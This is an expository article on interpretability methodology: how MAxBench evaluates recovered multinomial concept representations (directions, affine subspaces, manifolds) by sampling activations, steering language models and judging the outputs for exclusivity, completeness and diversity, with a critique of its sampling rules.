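# Evaluating Recovered Concept Representations by Sampling and Decoding

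## What is a recovered concept representation, and why test it by sampling?

A recovered concept representation is a region in a neural network's activations where, according to an interpretability method, the network represents a concept such as animals, countries or days of the week. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a trained network represent, and many of its methods propose a line or curve along which a concept lies. Researchers can test such a proposal by drawing random points from the region, having the model turn each point into text, and reading the texts. If the model represents animals there, each text should mention animals, and the texts together should cover many kinds. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) develops this test into a benchmark for language models.

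### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each token. That list is the token's activation. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, updates the list in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Neither block overwrites the list. Each one computes a second list of the same length and adds it to the first. If x(l) is the activation that enters layer l, then, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets it out:

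x(mid) = x(l) + attention(x(l))

x(l+1) = x(mid) + feedforward(x(mid))

The model converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

The residual stream is the running total that passes up through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed treating it as the main channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. Each token has its own stream. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers.

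A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, one per number. Interpretability methods look for concepts in this space, called activation space. Every later block works from the same running total, so changing an activation at one layer changes the input to everything above it. Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change what it writes.

### From one direction to many values

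The simplest idea about where a concept might be is that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) informally put it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The idea was widely used well before anyone defined it precisely, and *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, still describes the field as having lacked a rigorous formulation.

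A binary concept is either present or absent. Refusal is the standard example, since a chat model either declines a request or goes along with it. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction mediates this choice. One common way to find such a direction is to take the model's average activation on requests it refuses and subtract its average activation on requests it answers. Moving an activation along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving it the opposite way makes the model more likely to comply.

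ANIMALS is different because it is a multinomial concept, meaning one with many values. A single direction might well separate text about animals from text about tax law, but moving further along it does not determine whether the model writes about a lion or a newt. Arranging the values along the direction, with mammals at one end and fish at the other, would impose an order on the categories that there is no reason to expect. Three categories that are all equally far apart need a plane, four need three dimensions, and six need five. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) state in their slides for *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that a linear direction can only encode a binary concept.

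There is some evidence that models use more than one dimension for such concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined a representation as irreducibly multi-dimensional if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional parts that either vary independently or never occur together. The days of the week, which tend to form a circle in activation space, illustrate this definition. A point on a circle has two coordinates, but fixing one leaves at most two options for the other, so the coordinates are not independent, and most points need both. Aaron Mueller, a co-author of MAxBench, goes further in a talk abstract for the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute*, writing that single directions are not enough even for simple concepts. The abstract gives no figures, so it is better read as his position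 than as a result.

### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

Write d for the length of an activation. The shapes that matter here are these:

- A direction is a single vector v with d entries. The points it covers are qv for every real number q, which together make a straight line through the origin (the point where all d numbers are zero).
- A linear subspace is the set {Lq : q ∈ ℝᵏ}. L is a matrix whose k columns are the basis directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and q is a list of k weights. The number k is the rank. A direction is the case k = 1.
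- An affine subspace is the set {Lq + b : q ∈ ℝᵏ}. The extra vector b is the offset, and it moves the whole subspace away from the origin. Researchers usually set b to the mean of the activations they collected for the concept.
- A manifold is a line or surface that may bend, although any small enough piece of it looks flat. For the purposes of this test it is usually a curve {γ(s) : 0 ≤ s < K}, where K is the number of values the concept has and γ(s) is the point that the curve has reached at position s. The curve passes through the centroid of each value, meaning the average activation for Monday, then for Tuesday, and so on.

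A two-dimensional example shows how the shapes differ. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, so activation space is a plane, and its activations for mammals, birds and fish cluster around (−2, 3), (0, 3) and (2, 3). A line through the origin can pass through only one of these points. A linear subspace of rank 2 contains all three, but it also contains every other point in the plane. The affine subspace with offset (0, 3) and one horizontal basis direction is the horizontal line at height 3, which passes through all three points and excludes most of the plane.

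A real model has more dimensions, and adding one basis direction that points towards the offset is always enough to make a linear subspace include an affine one. But the enlarged subspace also includes the origin and the region on the far side of the origin, where the concept may be absent.

If the seven days of the week lie around a small circle centred on (0, 3), no straight line passes through all seven, and the smallest flat shape that holds them is again the entire sheet. A curve that follows the circle holds all seven points but leaves out the middle. The average of the seven days is in the middle, so an affine subspace centred on the average is centred on a point that corresponds to no day. Only testing can show whether a model would still produce a day of the week from such a point.

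### Every method returns something

A recovery method is a procedure that takes in activations and always returns one of these shapes. For instance, principal component analysis finds the k directions along which a cloud of points varies most. It will find k directions in any cloud with enough spread, whether the points come from sentences about animals or from sentences about nothing in particular. A low-dimensional output is therefore little evidence about the model, since the method could not have produced anything else.

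This worry has already been raised about a published geometry. Park and his co-authors reported that concepts with many values form polytopes, solids with flat faces and sharp corners, and that hierarchically related concepts lie at right angles to each other. The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argued in response, in December 2024, that both patterns appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. If that is right, finding a polytope is weak evidence that the model organises the concept as one. To address the same concern, Appapogu and colleagues ran their own recovery methods on a control list of unrelated nouns, including "chair", "city" and "bread", which have no obvious reason to share a subspace.

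A second difficulty is comparing the shapes with one another. Measuring only how close the recorded activations lie to each shape favours the largest and least informative one. For a subspace, adding basis directions can never increase that distance, and it reaches zero when the subspace fills the whole space. Classification accuracy suits a method that trains a classifier, but not one that fits a curve through seven centroids. The correct structure is known only in toy models where researchers built it in themselves. The candidates also vary widely. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) argues for many local subspaces, each describing its own neighbourhood of activation space, instead of a few directions that apply everywhere.

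Sampling avoids most of this because it needs only a rule for drawing points from the shape. Each point is a list of d numbers like any other activation, whether it came from a line, a plane or a curve, so the model can turn it into text in the same way and the same judge can grade the text.

However, the test also evaluates the sampling rule. A subspace extends without limit, so the evaluator must choose how far from the centre to sample, and a poor choice could make a good subspace look bad.

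### The three stages, with ANIMALS as the example

To recover the representations, Appapogu and colleagues first chose thirty animals, five each from the mammals, reptiles, birds, amphibians, fish and insects, and had GPT-5 write 100 sentences for each animal, all ending in the animal's name. One sentence describes a big cat with a mane, the king of the beasts, and ends in "lion". The researchers removed the final word, gave the model the rest, and recorded the residual-stream activation at the last remaining token, at one fixed layer. The activation therefore comes from the point where the model should be about to output the animal's name, which has not appeared in its input.

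Models differ in how often they are about to name the right animal. Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the four tested, ranked the right animal first for 46.5% of the ANIMALS sentences and among its top five guesses for 70.7%. For the much larger Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 82.1% and 94.2%. A guess counted if it matched the beginning of the name. So a fair share of the small model's "lion" activations come from cases where "lion" was not its top guess, though another animal may have been.

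The researchers also held back some animals, and in some runs a whole category such as fish, because in practice nobody can list every animal in advance and a good representation should extend to the missing ones. A recovery method then takes the remaining activations and returns a shape, which for an affine method of rank 4 consists of four basis directions and an offset.

In the second stage, sampling and decoding, the researchers drew points from the recovered subspace and used each one to steer the model while it responded to an everyday instruction that did not ask for animals. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a public collection of prompts for testing chat models. The researchers steered at the same layer the activations came from, blending the sampled point into the model's existing activation. With 30 points for each of five test prompts, one recovered subspace yields 150 responses.

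In the last stage, a language model acting as judge grades whether each response contains an animal in the literal sense, so a response that mentions only a Jaguar car does not get full marks. The judge also lists every animal mentioned and its category, and a formula turns these lists into a measure of spread. If all 150 responses mention lions and no other animal, the subspace has kept to the concept, which the benchmark calls exclusivity, but has covered very little of it, which the benchmark calls completeness. If the responses range from newts to eagles but half of them contain no animal, the subspace has covered more of the concept but has not kept to it. The judge also checks that each response is readable and still attempts the instruction, since steering too strongly can make a model's output incoherent.

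### Where the test came from

*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, brings the main ideas together. It treats affine subspaces, with or without an offset, as the many-dimensional version of a direction. It proposes ways to find these subspaces and evaluates them by precision (the share of retrieved items that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant items that are retrieved). It also presents steering with sampled points as an application, which is attractive because the steered model produces varied output on the concept.

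MAxBench followed in September 2026 and used sampling to evaluate recovered representations. It does not cite the conference paper, but the shared method and vocabulary make it fairly safe to infer that it built on that work. It took three of its scores from AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark, added a score for diversity, and widened the comparison to ten recovery methods, six concepts and four models. The shapes now include curves, but the available method for fitting a curve needs ordered values, such as days or years. Animals have no such order, so for ANIMALS the benchmark has so far compared only uncurved shapes.

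## What do exclusivity and completeness require?

A representation of ANIMALS is exclusive if it contains only animals, and complete if it contains all of them. Appapogu and colleagues define a concept representation as one from which everything relevant to the concept, and nothing unrelated to it, should be extractable. Ideally, they add, directions at right angles to the representation should hold no further information specific to the concept. Their evaluation applies both requirements to samples, so points drawn from the representation should decode only to valid instances of the concept and together cover its full range of values and categories.

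The benchmark measures the sampling version. Appapogu and colleagues say one would intuitively expect a faithful representation to satisfy it, but a representation can satisfy either version and fail the other.

### Why the two versions differ

Extracting information starts from an activation x that the model has already produced. For a subspace with basis L, the obvious way is to train a classifier on the k numbers Lᵀx, which are the activation's coordinates along the basis directions. Sampling instead starts from k numbers q that the evaluator picks. The evaluator then builds the point Lq + b and looks at what the model writes.

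The offset b matters only for sampling. Subtracting b from every activation before taking coordinates shifts all the coordinates by the same constant, Lᵀb, which a classifier can adjust for. Changing b therefore moves every sample but does not change the extractable information.

Suppose again that a model's activations have only two numbers, with mammals, birds and fish around (−2, 3), (0, 3) and (2, 3), and text on other subjects around height 0. The horizontal coordinate separates the three animal categories, and an activation has the same horizontal coordinate on a horizontal line at height 3 as on one at height 0. A classifier can therefore tell the categories apart equally well with either line. But samples from the line at height 3 land among the animals, while those from the line at height 0 land among the other subjects.

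Even the line at height 3 does not satisfy the information version. A sentence about tax law at (2, 0) has the same horizontal coordinate as a sentence about fish. Only the vertical coordinate separates animals from other subjects, and the vertical direction is at right angles to the line, where there should be nothing specific to the concept. If the offset counts as part of the representation, every sample has the right height, which works for generating text about animals. But Appapogu and colleagues also want the representation to support recognising animals, which requires measuring an activation's height rather than assuming it.

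The versions also differ on exclusivity. Suppose moving along one basis direction changes "lion" to "lions". Whether a noun is singular or plural has nothing to do with animals, so the subspace contains unrelated information. It still satisfies the sampling version, because every sample decodes to an animal. The versions can differ on completeness too if a model represents animals in two places. A subspace containing one of the copies could yield every animal, although the other copy lies outside it.

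A good sampling result is therefore weak evidence that the information stays inside the recovered region. Probing and erasure tests, which measure quantities such as retention and leakage, provide more direct evidence.

### Three regions that fail

The benchmark's own categories give concrete cases. Its ANIMALS data cover six categories, and its VEHICLES data cover road, rail, air and water.

Suppose a method recovers a small region around the activations for beavers, lions, giraffes, horses and koalas. Every sample decodes to a mammal, so exclusivity is perfect, but the other five animal categories never appear. A score based only on whether each response mentions an animal would still be perfect. Appapogu and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations of steering had this flaw because they measured whether the concept appeared but not how much of it the outputs covered.

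Suppose the target concept is "animal", but the method instead recovers something like "things that move". The samples decode to newts and eagles, but also to ferries and helicopters. Completeness is intact because all the animals are there, but exclusivity is poor because vehicles are there too. Counting the different things in the outputs would make this region look better than one that yields only animals.

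A region can fail both criteria because it is centred in the wrong place. The line at height 0 has the right direction, but its samples contain hardly any animals. An evaluator can't tell from the outputs alone that the basis is sound and only the offset is wrong, so they have to change the offset while keeping the basis. Appapogu and colleagues did this by setting the offset of their affine methods to zero, and scores fell on all four models. They also scattered points in all directions around the concept's mean, using no recovered basis. On Gemma-3-1B this beat several methods centred on the origin, but it did much worse on the other three models, so a good centre is not always enough.

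### The same problem in image generation

Appapogu and colleagues liken exclusivity to precision and completeness to recall. However, a document search returns a finite list, whereas a subspace contains infinitely many points, and samples from it can decode to the same animal repeatedly.

Image generators are a closer match, because they also turn random points into outputs. Researchers evaluating image generators worked through much of the same problem several years earlier. MAxBench does not cite that work, so any influence is undocumented.

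*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) criticized the use of a single score to evaluate generative models. The usual score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of real and generated images after a neural network has converted them into lists of features. The paper showed two generators of handwritten digits with similar FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced realistic digits but only some of the ten, and the other produced poor digits that seemed to include all ten.

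They proposed the following definition. Let P be the distribution of real images and G the distribution of generated ones. G has precision α at recall β if there are distributions μ, ν_P and ν_G such that

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

G = αμ + (1 − α)ν_G

Here μ is a part that the two distributions share, ν_P is the part of the real images that the generator misses, and ν_G is the part of the generator's output that does not belong. The maximum precision is the share of generated images that fall where real images occur. The maximum recall is the share of real images that fall where generated images occur.

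The definition applies to ANIMALS if P gives equal weight to the six categories and G is the distribution of decoded samples. If all the samples are mammals, the highest precision is 1 and the highest recall is 1/6. If half are vehicles and the rest are spread evenly over the six categories, the highest precision is 1/2 and the highest recall is 1. If none are animals, both are zero.

Now suppose that 90% of the samples are mammals and each of the other five categories gets 2%. Every sample is an animal and every category appears, so the highest precision and the highest recall are both 1, but G cannot reach both at once. At a precision of 1 its recall is about 0.19, and at a recall of 1 its precision is 0.12. This is why Sajjadi and his co-authors reported a curve of attainable pairs instead of two numbers.

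They tested the idea by adding and removing classes, much as in the mammals and vehicles cases. They used five classes from ten-class image collections as the reference set and compared it with sets containing the first class, the first two, and so on up to all ten. Missing classes lowered recall and surplus classes lowered precision, as they should. On the CIFAR-10 images, FID gave the four-class and six-class sets similar scores, although one lacked a class and the other had one too many.

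### Does one newt count?

Later work mostly dropped the curve. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) objected that a curve doesn't settle which point on it to use, and that the algorithm for computing it gives wrong results when outputs are packed closely together. In one of the paper's tests, a face generator restricted to sharp but very similar faces should have had high precision and low recall, but it received the lowest precision of four versions.

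Their alternative estimates the region that each set of images occupies. It places a sphere around each image's features, with a radius that reaches the image's n-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and treats the union of the spheres as the region. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that isolated images distort this estimate. An outlier's neighbours are far away, so its sphere is very large, and a generator can raise its precision by filling that sphere with outputs. They proposed density and coverage as replacements. The four measures are:

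- Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one real image's sphere.
- Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one generated image's sphere.
- Density is the average number of real images' spheres that contain a generated image, divided by n. It can exceed 1.
- Coverage is the share of real images whose own sphere contains at least one generated image.

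In a toy case with one outlier, precision was 100% and density was 60%.

Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, observe that these later approaches concentrate on the extreme values of precision and recall, and they recover entire curves for most of them. For a concept like ANIMALS, a single newt among 150 responses is enough to count amphibians as covered, by analogy with coverage, but it adds very little to the curve. Appapogu and colleagues want samples that do not collapse to a narrow subset of the concept, which is closer to what the curve measures. They measure diversity with an entropy that is highest when the outputs are evenly spread.

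Naeem and colleagues also required that a perfect generator get a near-perfect score, but whether it does depends on the number of samples. With 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images from the same distribution and n = 5, they calculated an expected coverage of about 0.969. Small samples can fall much further short. Thirty random draws from thirty equally likely animals would miss about eleven of them on average, so a short list of animals can mean that the evaluator drew too few points.

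### Where the analogy strains

An image generator has its own distribution because its designers specify how to draw the random input, so we can refer to the generator's precision. A subspace is an unbounded set of points with no distribution of its own, so exclusivity and completeness in the sampling version depend on both the subspace and the rule for drawing points from it.

Suppose that, on the line at height 3, the model writes about mammals when the horizontal coordinate is between −3 and −1, birds between −1 and 1, fish between 1 and 3, and no animal elsewhere. Suppose also that we draw this coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.3, more than 99.9% of the samples give birds. With σ = 2, about 87% give an animal, and all three categories are common. With σ = 10, only about 24% give an animal, but these are split almost evenly among the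 three categories. The same line can therefore look exclusive but incomplete, fairly good on both criteria, or diverse but far from exclusive, depending on σ.

Image generators have a comparable setting called truncation, which limits how much the outputs vary. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that maximum truncation gave high precision and zero recall, and that precision fell and recall rose as they relaxed it. They thought the right balance depends on the intended application. It is less clear how to choose the balance for a concept representation, because the purpose is to find out where the model represents the concept. Appapogu and colleagues choose σ empirically, so that samples stay within the typical range of the model's activations.

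The analogy also fails because there is no reference distribution for a concept. Researchers can compare an image generator's output with a collection of real images. Even with a complete list of animals, it would be unclear how much weight to give each one. English text mentions dogs far more often than axolotls. A region whose samples reproduced those frequencies would match ordinary usage but look less complete than one that gave mammals and amphibians equal shares. The six ANIMALS categories come from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, but the evaluator chooses to treat them as equally important.

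### Completeness as accounting for a model's predictions

In the literature on explaining neural networks through concepts, completeness usually has a different meaning. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to a set of concepts, and the question is whether the set is sufficient to account for a model's predictions. They first reduce each activation to scores for how strongly the concepts are present. They then train a mapping from those scores back into activation space, feed the result through the rest of the model, and record the accuracy. The completeness score is

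η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

If a model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone can be right 70% of the time, the completeness score is 0.75. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves what the accuracy term measures when there is one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction. This term is 0.5 if both predictions are equally likely once the concept is known, and 1 if the concept determines the prediction.

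Yeh and colleagues give an example in which a set of concepts is useless if one is missing. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and each input is an independent coin toss. Someone who knows all but one of the inputs can still only guess the output, so the completeness of the known inputs is 0. Adding the last input raises it to 1.

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, extended this approach to concepts that are subspaces of any dimension, and Appapogu and colleagues cite them for that idea. Vielhaben and her co-authors worked with the last hidden layer of image classifiers, where the score for a class is the dot product of the activation with a weight vector w, plus a constant. They split the activation into one part for each concept and a remainder outside all the concepts. The parts' contributions add up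 exactly to the class score, apart from the constant. That sum is exact for any choice of concepts, because it includes the remainder, so it is no evidence that the concepts are good ones. The informative quantity is

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

where w⊥ is the part of the weight vector outside all the concepts. In their experiments they chose the number of concepts so that η reached 0.5.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, distinguish two meanings of completeness. Model completeness is how well the concepts can reproduce the model's outputs. Attribution completeness is whether the contributions assigned to the concepts, together with a baseline, add up to the prediction. They also prove that if the concepts can reproduce the activations with an average error of r, and the rest of the network magnifies differences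 by a factor of at most M, then the best reconstruction of the outputs from the concepts has an error of at most M × r.

These scores don't measure whether a representation of ANIMALS covers all the animals. Concepts such as windows, livery and tyres might account for most of a classifier's score for police vans without covering every kind of tyre. Conversely, a subspace that yields every animal would explain very little about how a model answers questions on tax law. The scores also have no counterpart to exclusivity. The whole activation space is trivially complete, since it retains everything the rest of the model needs, but it is useless as a representation of animals.

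## How are points drawn from a linear or affine subspace?

To draw a point from a flat region, an evaluator needs a basis L, an offset b and a weight for each basis direction. The recovery method supplies L and b. The evaluator draws the weights at random and has to choose only their standard deviation, σ. Appapogu and colleagues apply one sampling rule to all nine of their methods that return flat regions, so that differences in score should come from L and b. This requires the rule to suit all nine methods about equally well, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

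### One direction through the origin

The simplest method is difference in means, which subtracts one average from another, as described earlier for refusal. The benchmark's name for the single-direction version is DiffMean-r1. The researchers scale the difference to length one, use it as the only column of L, and set b to zero.

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning) also returns one direction with b = 0, but it learns the direction by training. It is trained to find a direction that both detects the concept and steers the model towards it. *AXBENCH* (2025) grades control methods on both abilities. Unlike the other methods, ReFT-r1 needs pairs of responses to the same instruction, which GPT-5 wrote for MAxBench. For example, when the instruction is to write a sentence about a busy city, one response includes pigeons and the other leaves them out.

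### Subspaces centred on the concept's mean

Five of the methods return an affine subspace, and all five use the same offset, which is the mean of the activations collected for the concept. They need no examples of text without the concept. They differ only in how they find L:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the k directions of greatest variation around the mean. This variation includes everything that differs between the sentences, so a basis direction may reflect wording and not which animal comes next.
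- Pairwise difference in means first averages the activations for each animal, which removes much of the effect of wording. It then subtracts the averages from each other, pair by pair. Thirty animals give 435 difference vectors. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best account for a set of vectors, reduces these to k.
- Factor analysis models each activation as x = μ + Lz + ε. Here μ is the mean, z is a list of k hidden factors, and ε is noise with its own variance for each of the activation's d numbers. If one of those numbers fluctuates a lot independently of the rest, PCA may spend a basis direction on it, while factor analysis can treat it as noise.
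- A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the animal from the activation. It learns one weight vector per animal, and a singular value decomposition reduces these vectors to k directions. The result favours directions that help tell animals apart, even if activations vary little along them.
- The Schatten probe adds a penalty that pushes the classifier to use fewer directions. The researchers then set k to the effective rank of the trained weights, which is an estimate of how many directions the classifier really uses.

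A linear probe also learns a constant for each animal, but these thirty constants cannot be used as the offset, which has one number for each dimension of activation space.

Pairwise difference in means gives the same basis as running PCA on the thirty animal averages, because along any direction the squared differences between all pairs of averages add up to thirty times the sum of their squared distances from the common mean. The method can supply at most 29 directions for the animals and six for the days of the week. The benchmark tries ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, stopping at 4 for days, so it stays within these limits.

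The shared offset depends on which values the researchers collected. In the earlier two-dimensional example, mammals, birds and fish lie at −2, 0 and 2 on a horizontal line at height 3, and the model writes about fish when the coordinate is between 1 and 3. If the researchers hold out fish, the method can still recover the correct line from mammals and birds, but the mean moves from 0 to −1. With σ = 2, the share of samples that produce text about fish then falls from about 24% to 14%. So sampling can produce a held-out category too rarely even when the representation includes it. Appapogu and colleagues leave other ways of estimating the offset to future work.

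### Regions learned from general text

The remaining two methods start from models of activation space that researchers trained on general text without targeting any particular concept, so the evaluator has to find the parts of each model that correspond to animals.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The benchmark uses publicly released autoencoders, and those for the two Gemma models have about 65,000 features each. To choose among the features, Appapogu and colleagues convert each feature's strength into a yes or no at nine thresholds. They compare the results with the true labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The columns of L are the k features with the highest scores, and b is zero.

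This selection favors broad features over narrow ones. Suppose half the activations come from text about animals, and a sixth of those involve birds. A feature that responds to every bird and nothing else scores about 0.30, while one that responds to 80% of all animals and 10% of the other text scores about 0.70. The top features may therefore mostly indicate that some animal is present, so changing their weights might not change which animal the model writes about.

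A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) models activation space as many overlapping Gaussian clouds, called components, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. Appapogu and colleagues trained mixtures of 9,000 components on the Pile, a large collection of general text, with a separate mixture for each rank. For any activation, the mixture gives the probability that each component produced it. For each component, they average this probability over activations with the concept and subtract the average over activations without it. They keep the component with the largest difference and use its centre as b and its directions as L.

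Keeping only one component is a questionable choice for a concept with many values. *From Directions to Regions*, which introduced MFA to language models, reports that broad concepts often span several neighbouring components. For example, emotions were split among components for happiness, surprise and others. The researchers used a language model to compare each of 670 components with its three nearest neighbours. In this comparison, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. If a mixture splits ANIMALS in the same way, the chosen component may contain mostly birds, and its low completeness would be partly due to selecting only one component. Sampling from several high-scoring components would be one way to check this.

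### The rule and the length of a sample

Once L and b are fixed, a sample is

p = Lz + b, with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Each of the k weights in z is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The same rule applies to a linear subspace, with b = 0.

The length of p, called its norm, matters because a model's real activations have norms within a certain range. A point far outside that range might produce strange output even if it lies in the right subspace. The squared norm expands to

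‖p‖² = ‖b‖² + 2bᵀLz + ‖Lz‖²

The middle term averages to zero, because positive and negative weights are equally likely. The columns of L have length one and are at right angles to each other, so the last term is the sum of the k squared weights, each of which averages σ². The expected squared norm is therefore

E‖p‖² = ‖b‖² + kσ²

and its square root is a reasonable guide to how long a typical sample is.

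Because of the factor k, samples drawn with the same σ tend to land further from the centre as the rank rises. About 68% of samples land within σ of the centre at rank 1, 39% at rank 2, and less than one in ten million at rank 16. The probability density at rank 16 is still highest at the centre, but there is so much more space further out that 90% of samples land between about 2.8σ and 5.1σ away. A σ that suits one rank can be far too large for another, so the benchmark sets σ separately for each method and rank.

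### How MAxBench chooses σ

Appapogu and colleagues begin with the norms of real activations. They run 805 AlpacaEval instructions through the model, record the norm of the activation at each instruction's last token, and note the smallest and largest values, r_min and r_max. The choice of σ then has four steps:

1. Take ten candidate values of σ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from r_min to r_max.
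2. Draw 500 points from the subspace with each candidate.
3. Count how many of the points have norms between r_min and r_max.
4. Keep the candidate with the most points in that range. If several tie, keep the largest.

The first step is a problem because the two limits are lengths of whole activations, but σ is the standard deviation of a single weight. It therefore underestimates the length of a sample, which combines k weights and an offset.

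Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Let the observed norms run from 100 to 150, and let the offset have a norm of 110 and be at right angles to the subspace. The smallest candidate is then σ = 100, which gives the following results:

| Rank k | Typical norm of a sample | Share of samples with norms from 100 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 69% |
| 2 | 179 | 41% |
| 4 | 228 | 10% |
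| 8 | 303 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 415 | less than 0.00001% |

The other nine candidates do worse at every rank. At rank 8, only about one of the 500 points would fall in the range, so the selection would be largely due to chance. At rank 16, all ten candidates would almost certainly score zero, and the tie-break would select the largest, σ = 150, which gives a typical norm of 610. Keeping the typical norm below 150 at this rank would require a σ of about 25 or less, and no candidate is that small.

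These figures are arithmetic on the rule as the paper prints it. They are not measurements from the released code, which may set σ differently. They also depend on how much a model's activations vary in length. For the smallest candidate to give a typical norm no greater than r_max, we need

r_max² ≥ ‖b‖² + k·r_min²

At rank 16, the longest observed activation must therefore be more than four times as long as the shortest. Some models may meet this condition, and the printed rule can work for those that do.

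Weaker steering shrinks the concept's mean and the random part of a sample by the same factor, so it would not correct a sample whose random part is too large. At rank 16 with σ = 100, a typical sample points about 75 degrees away from the mean, because most of it is random movement within the subspace. With σ = 15, the angle is about 29 degrees.

The benchmark found that the offset consistently helped, and that the scores of affine methods stayed fairly stable as rank increased. These results are hard to reconcile with such large samples, because if the offset were a minor part of each high-rank sample, removing it should make little difference. Perhaps the models' norms vary widely enough for the rule to work, or the code uses smaller values of σ than the paper describes. Even a small contribution from the offset might also be enough to help. Publishing the selected σ and the resulting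 norms for each run would show which explanation is correct.

Even with smaller candidates, the procedure would have a second weakness. When the offset's own norm is inside the range, the safest way to keep every sample in range is to make σ tiny, which makes all the samples almost identical to the mean. Choosing the largest σ among ties guards against this, but only if the candidates include values small enough to put all 500 points in range. If the candidates in the example started at 1, the procedure would settle near σ = 15 at rank 16 and give a typical norm of about 125. So the tie-break is sensible, but the lower limit of the candidates seems wrong. Dividing both limits by √k would also correct for rank, although the offset would still add some length.

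Even a well-chosen σ only ensures that samples have realistic norms. Two activations can have the same norm and be far apart, so a sample with a realistic norm may still lie in a part of the subspace that the model never uses. Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling depends on tuned settings and suggest looking for methods that don't need them.

### Half the samples point the wrong way

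A normal distribution centred on zero is symmetric, so z and −z are equally likely. When b = 0, the samples Lz and −Lz are therefore equally likely too.

This matters most for a method that returns one direction. The DiffMean-r1 direction points from text without animals towards text with animals. Under the printed rule, half of the weights are negative, so half of the samples point away from the concept. The same applies to ReFT-r1. In a linear subspace of higher rank, half of the samples also point away from the concept's mean, unless the mean is at right angles to the subspace. The released code might avoid this by keeping only positive weights, but the paper describes no such step.

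Affine methods don't have this problem because their samples spread out from the concept's mean. For the concept "animal", moving one way from the mean might lead to mammals and the other way to fish, and both are animals. The arbitrary sign of the directions PCA returns also makes no difference.

The comparison between directions and affine subspaces therefore depends on more than their shapes. Ordinary steering with a single direction adds a positive multiple of it, because the user wants more of the concept. For autoencoder features, however, *From Directions to Regions* tried both signs and reported the better one, because some features suppress a concept when their weight is positive.

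The effect on scores could be large. The judge gives each response between 0 and 2 points for containing the concept. If no sample that points away from the concept produced an animal, the average could not exceed 1, however good the direction was. DiffMean-r1, ReFT-r1 and the autoencoder features all averaged below 1 on all four models. The sign problem could explain these low averages, but so could poor directions.

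Sampling along a single direction also produces many points that are too short, because the normal distribution is densest near zero. With observed norms of 100 to 150 and b = 0, the best σ is about 124. Only 19% of the samples then fall within the range, and 58% are too short. Half of the samples in range point away from the concept, so only about one sample in ten has a realistic length and points towards the concept.

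A fairer test of a single direction would draw only positive weights, within the range of projections seen in real animal activations. Alternatively, the evaluator could give DiffMean-r1 the same offset as the affine methods, so that its samples start from the concept's mean and move along the line between less and more animal-related text. With either change, one direction would still not cover all the animals, but low scores would be better evidence about the direction itself.

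### Two ways to sample autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders provide separate features rather than a ready-made subspace, so the evaluator must decide how to combine them. Appapogu and colleagues tried two ways.

In independent sampling, each draw picks one of the k selected features at random and produces a point along that feature's direction, using that feature's σ. The idea is that if every selected feature belongs to the concept, a sample from any one of them should stay within it. In combination sampling, the k directions form the basis, and each draw gives every feature a random weight. With one feature for birds and another for fish, independent sampling produces points on two separate lines, while combination sampling produces points across the plane containing both lines.

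Averaged over models and ranks, combination sampling performed slightly better than independent sampling. This is a little surprising because an autoencoder never assigns negative weights, and combination samples are more likely to include them. Independent sampling gives a negative weight half of the time. In combination sampling, all k weights are positive with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, which is 1 in 16 at rank 4 and 1 in 65,536 at rank 16, so almost every high-rank sample includes some features with the wrong sign. Mixing features may help enough to make up for this, or negative weights may do less harm than expected. Testing both methods with only positive weights would distinguish between these explanations.

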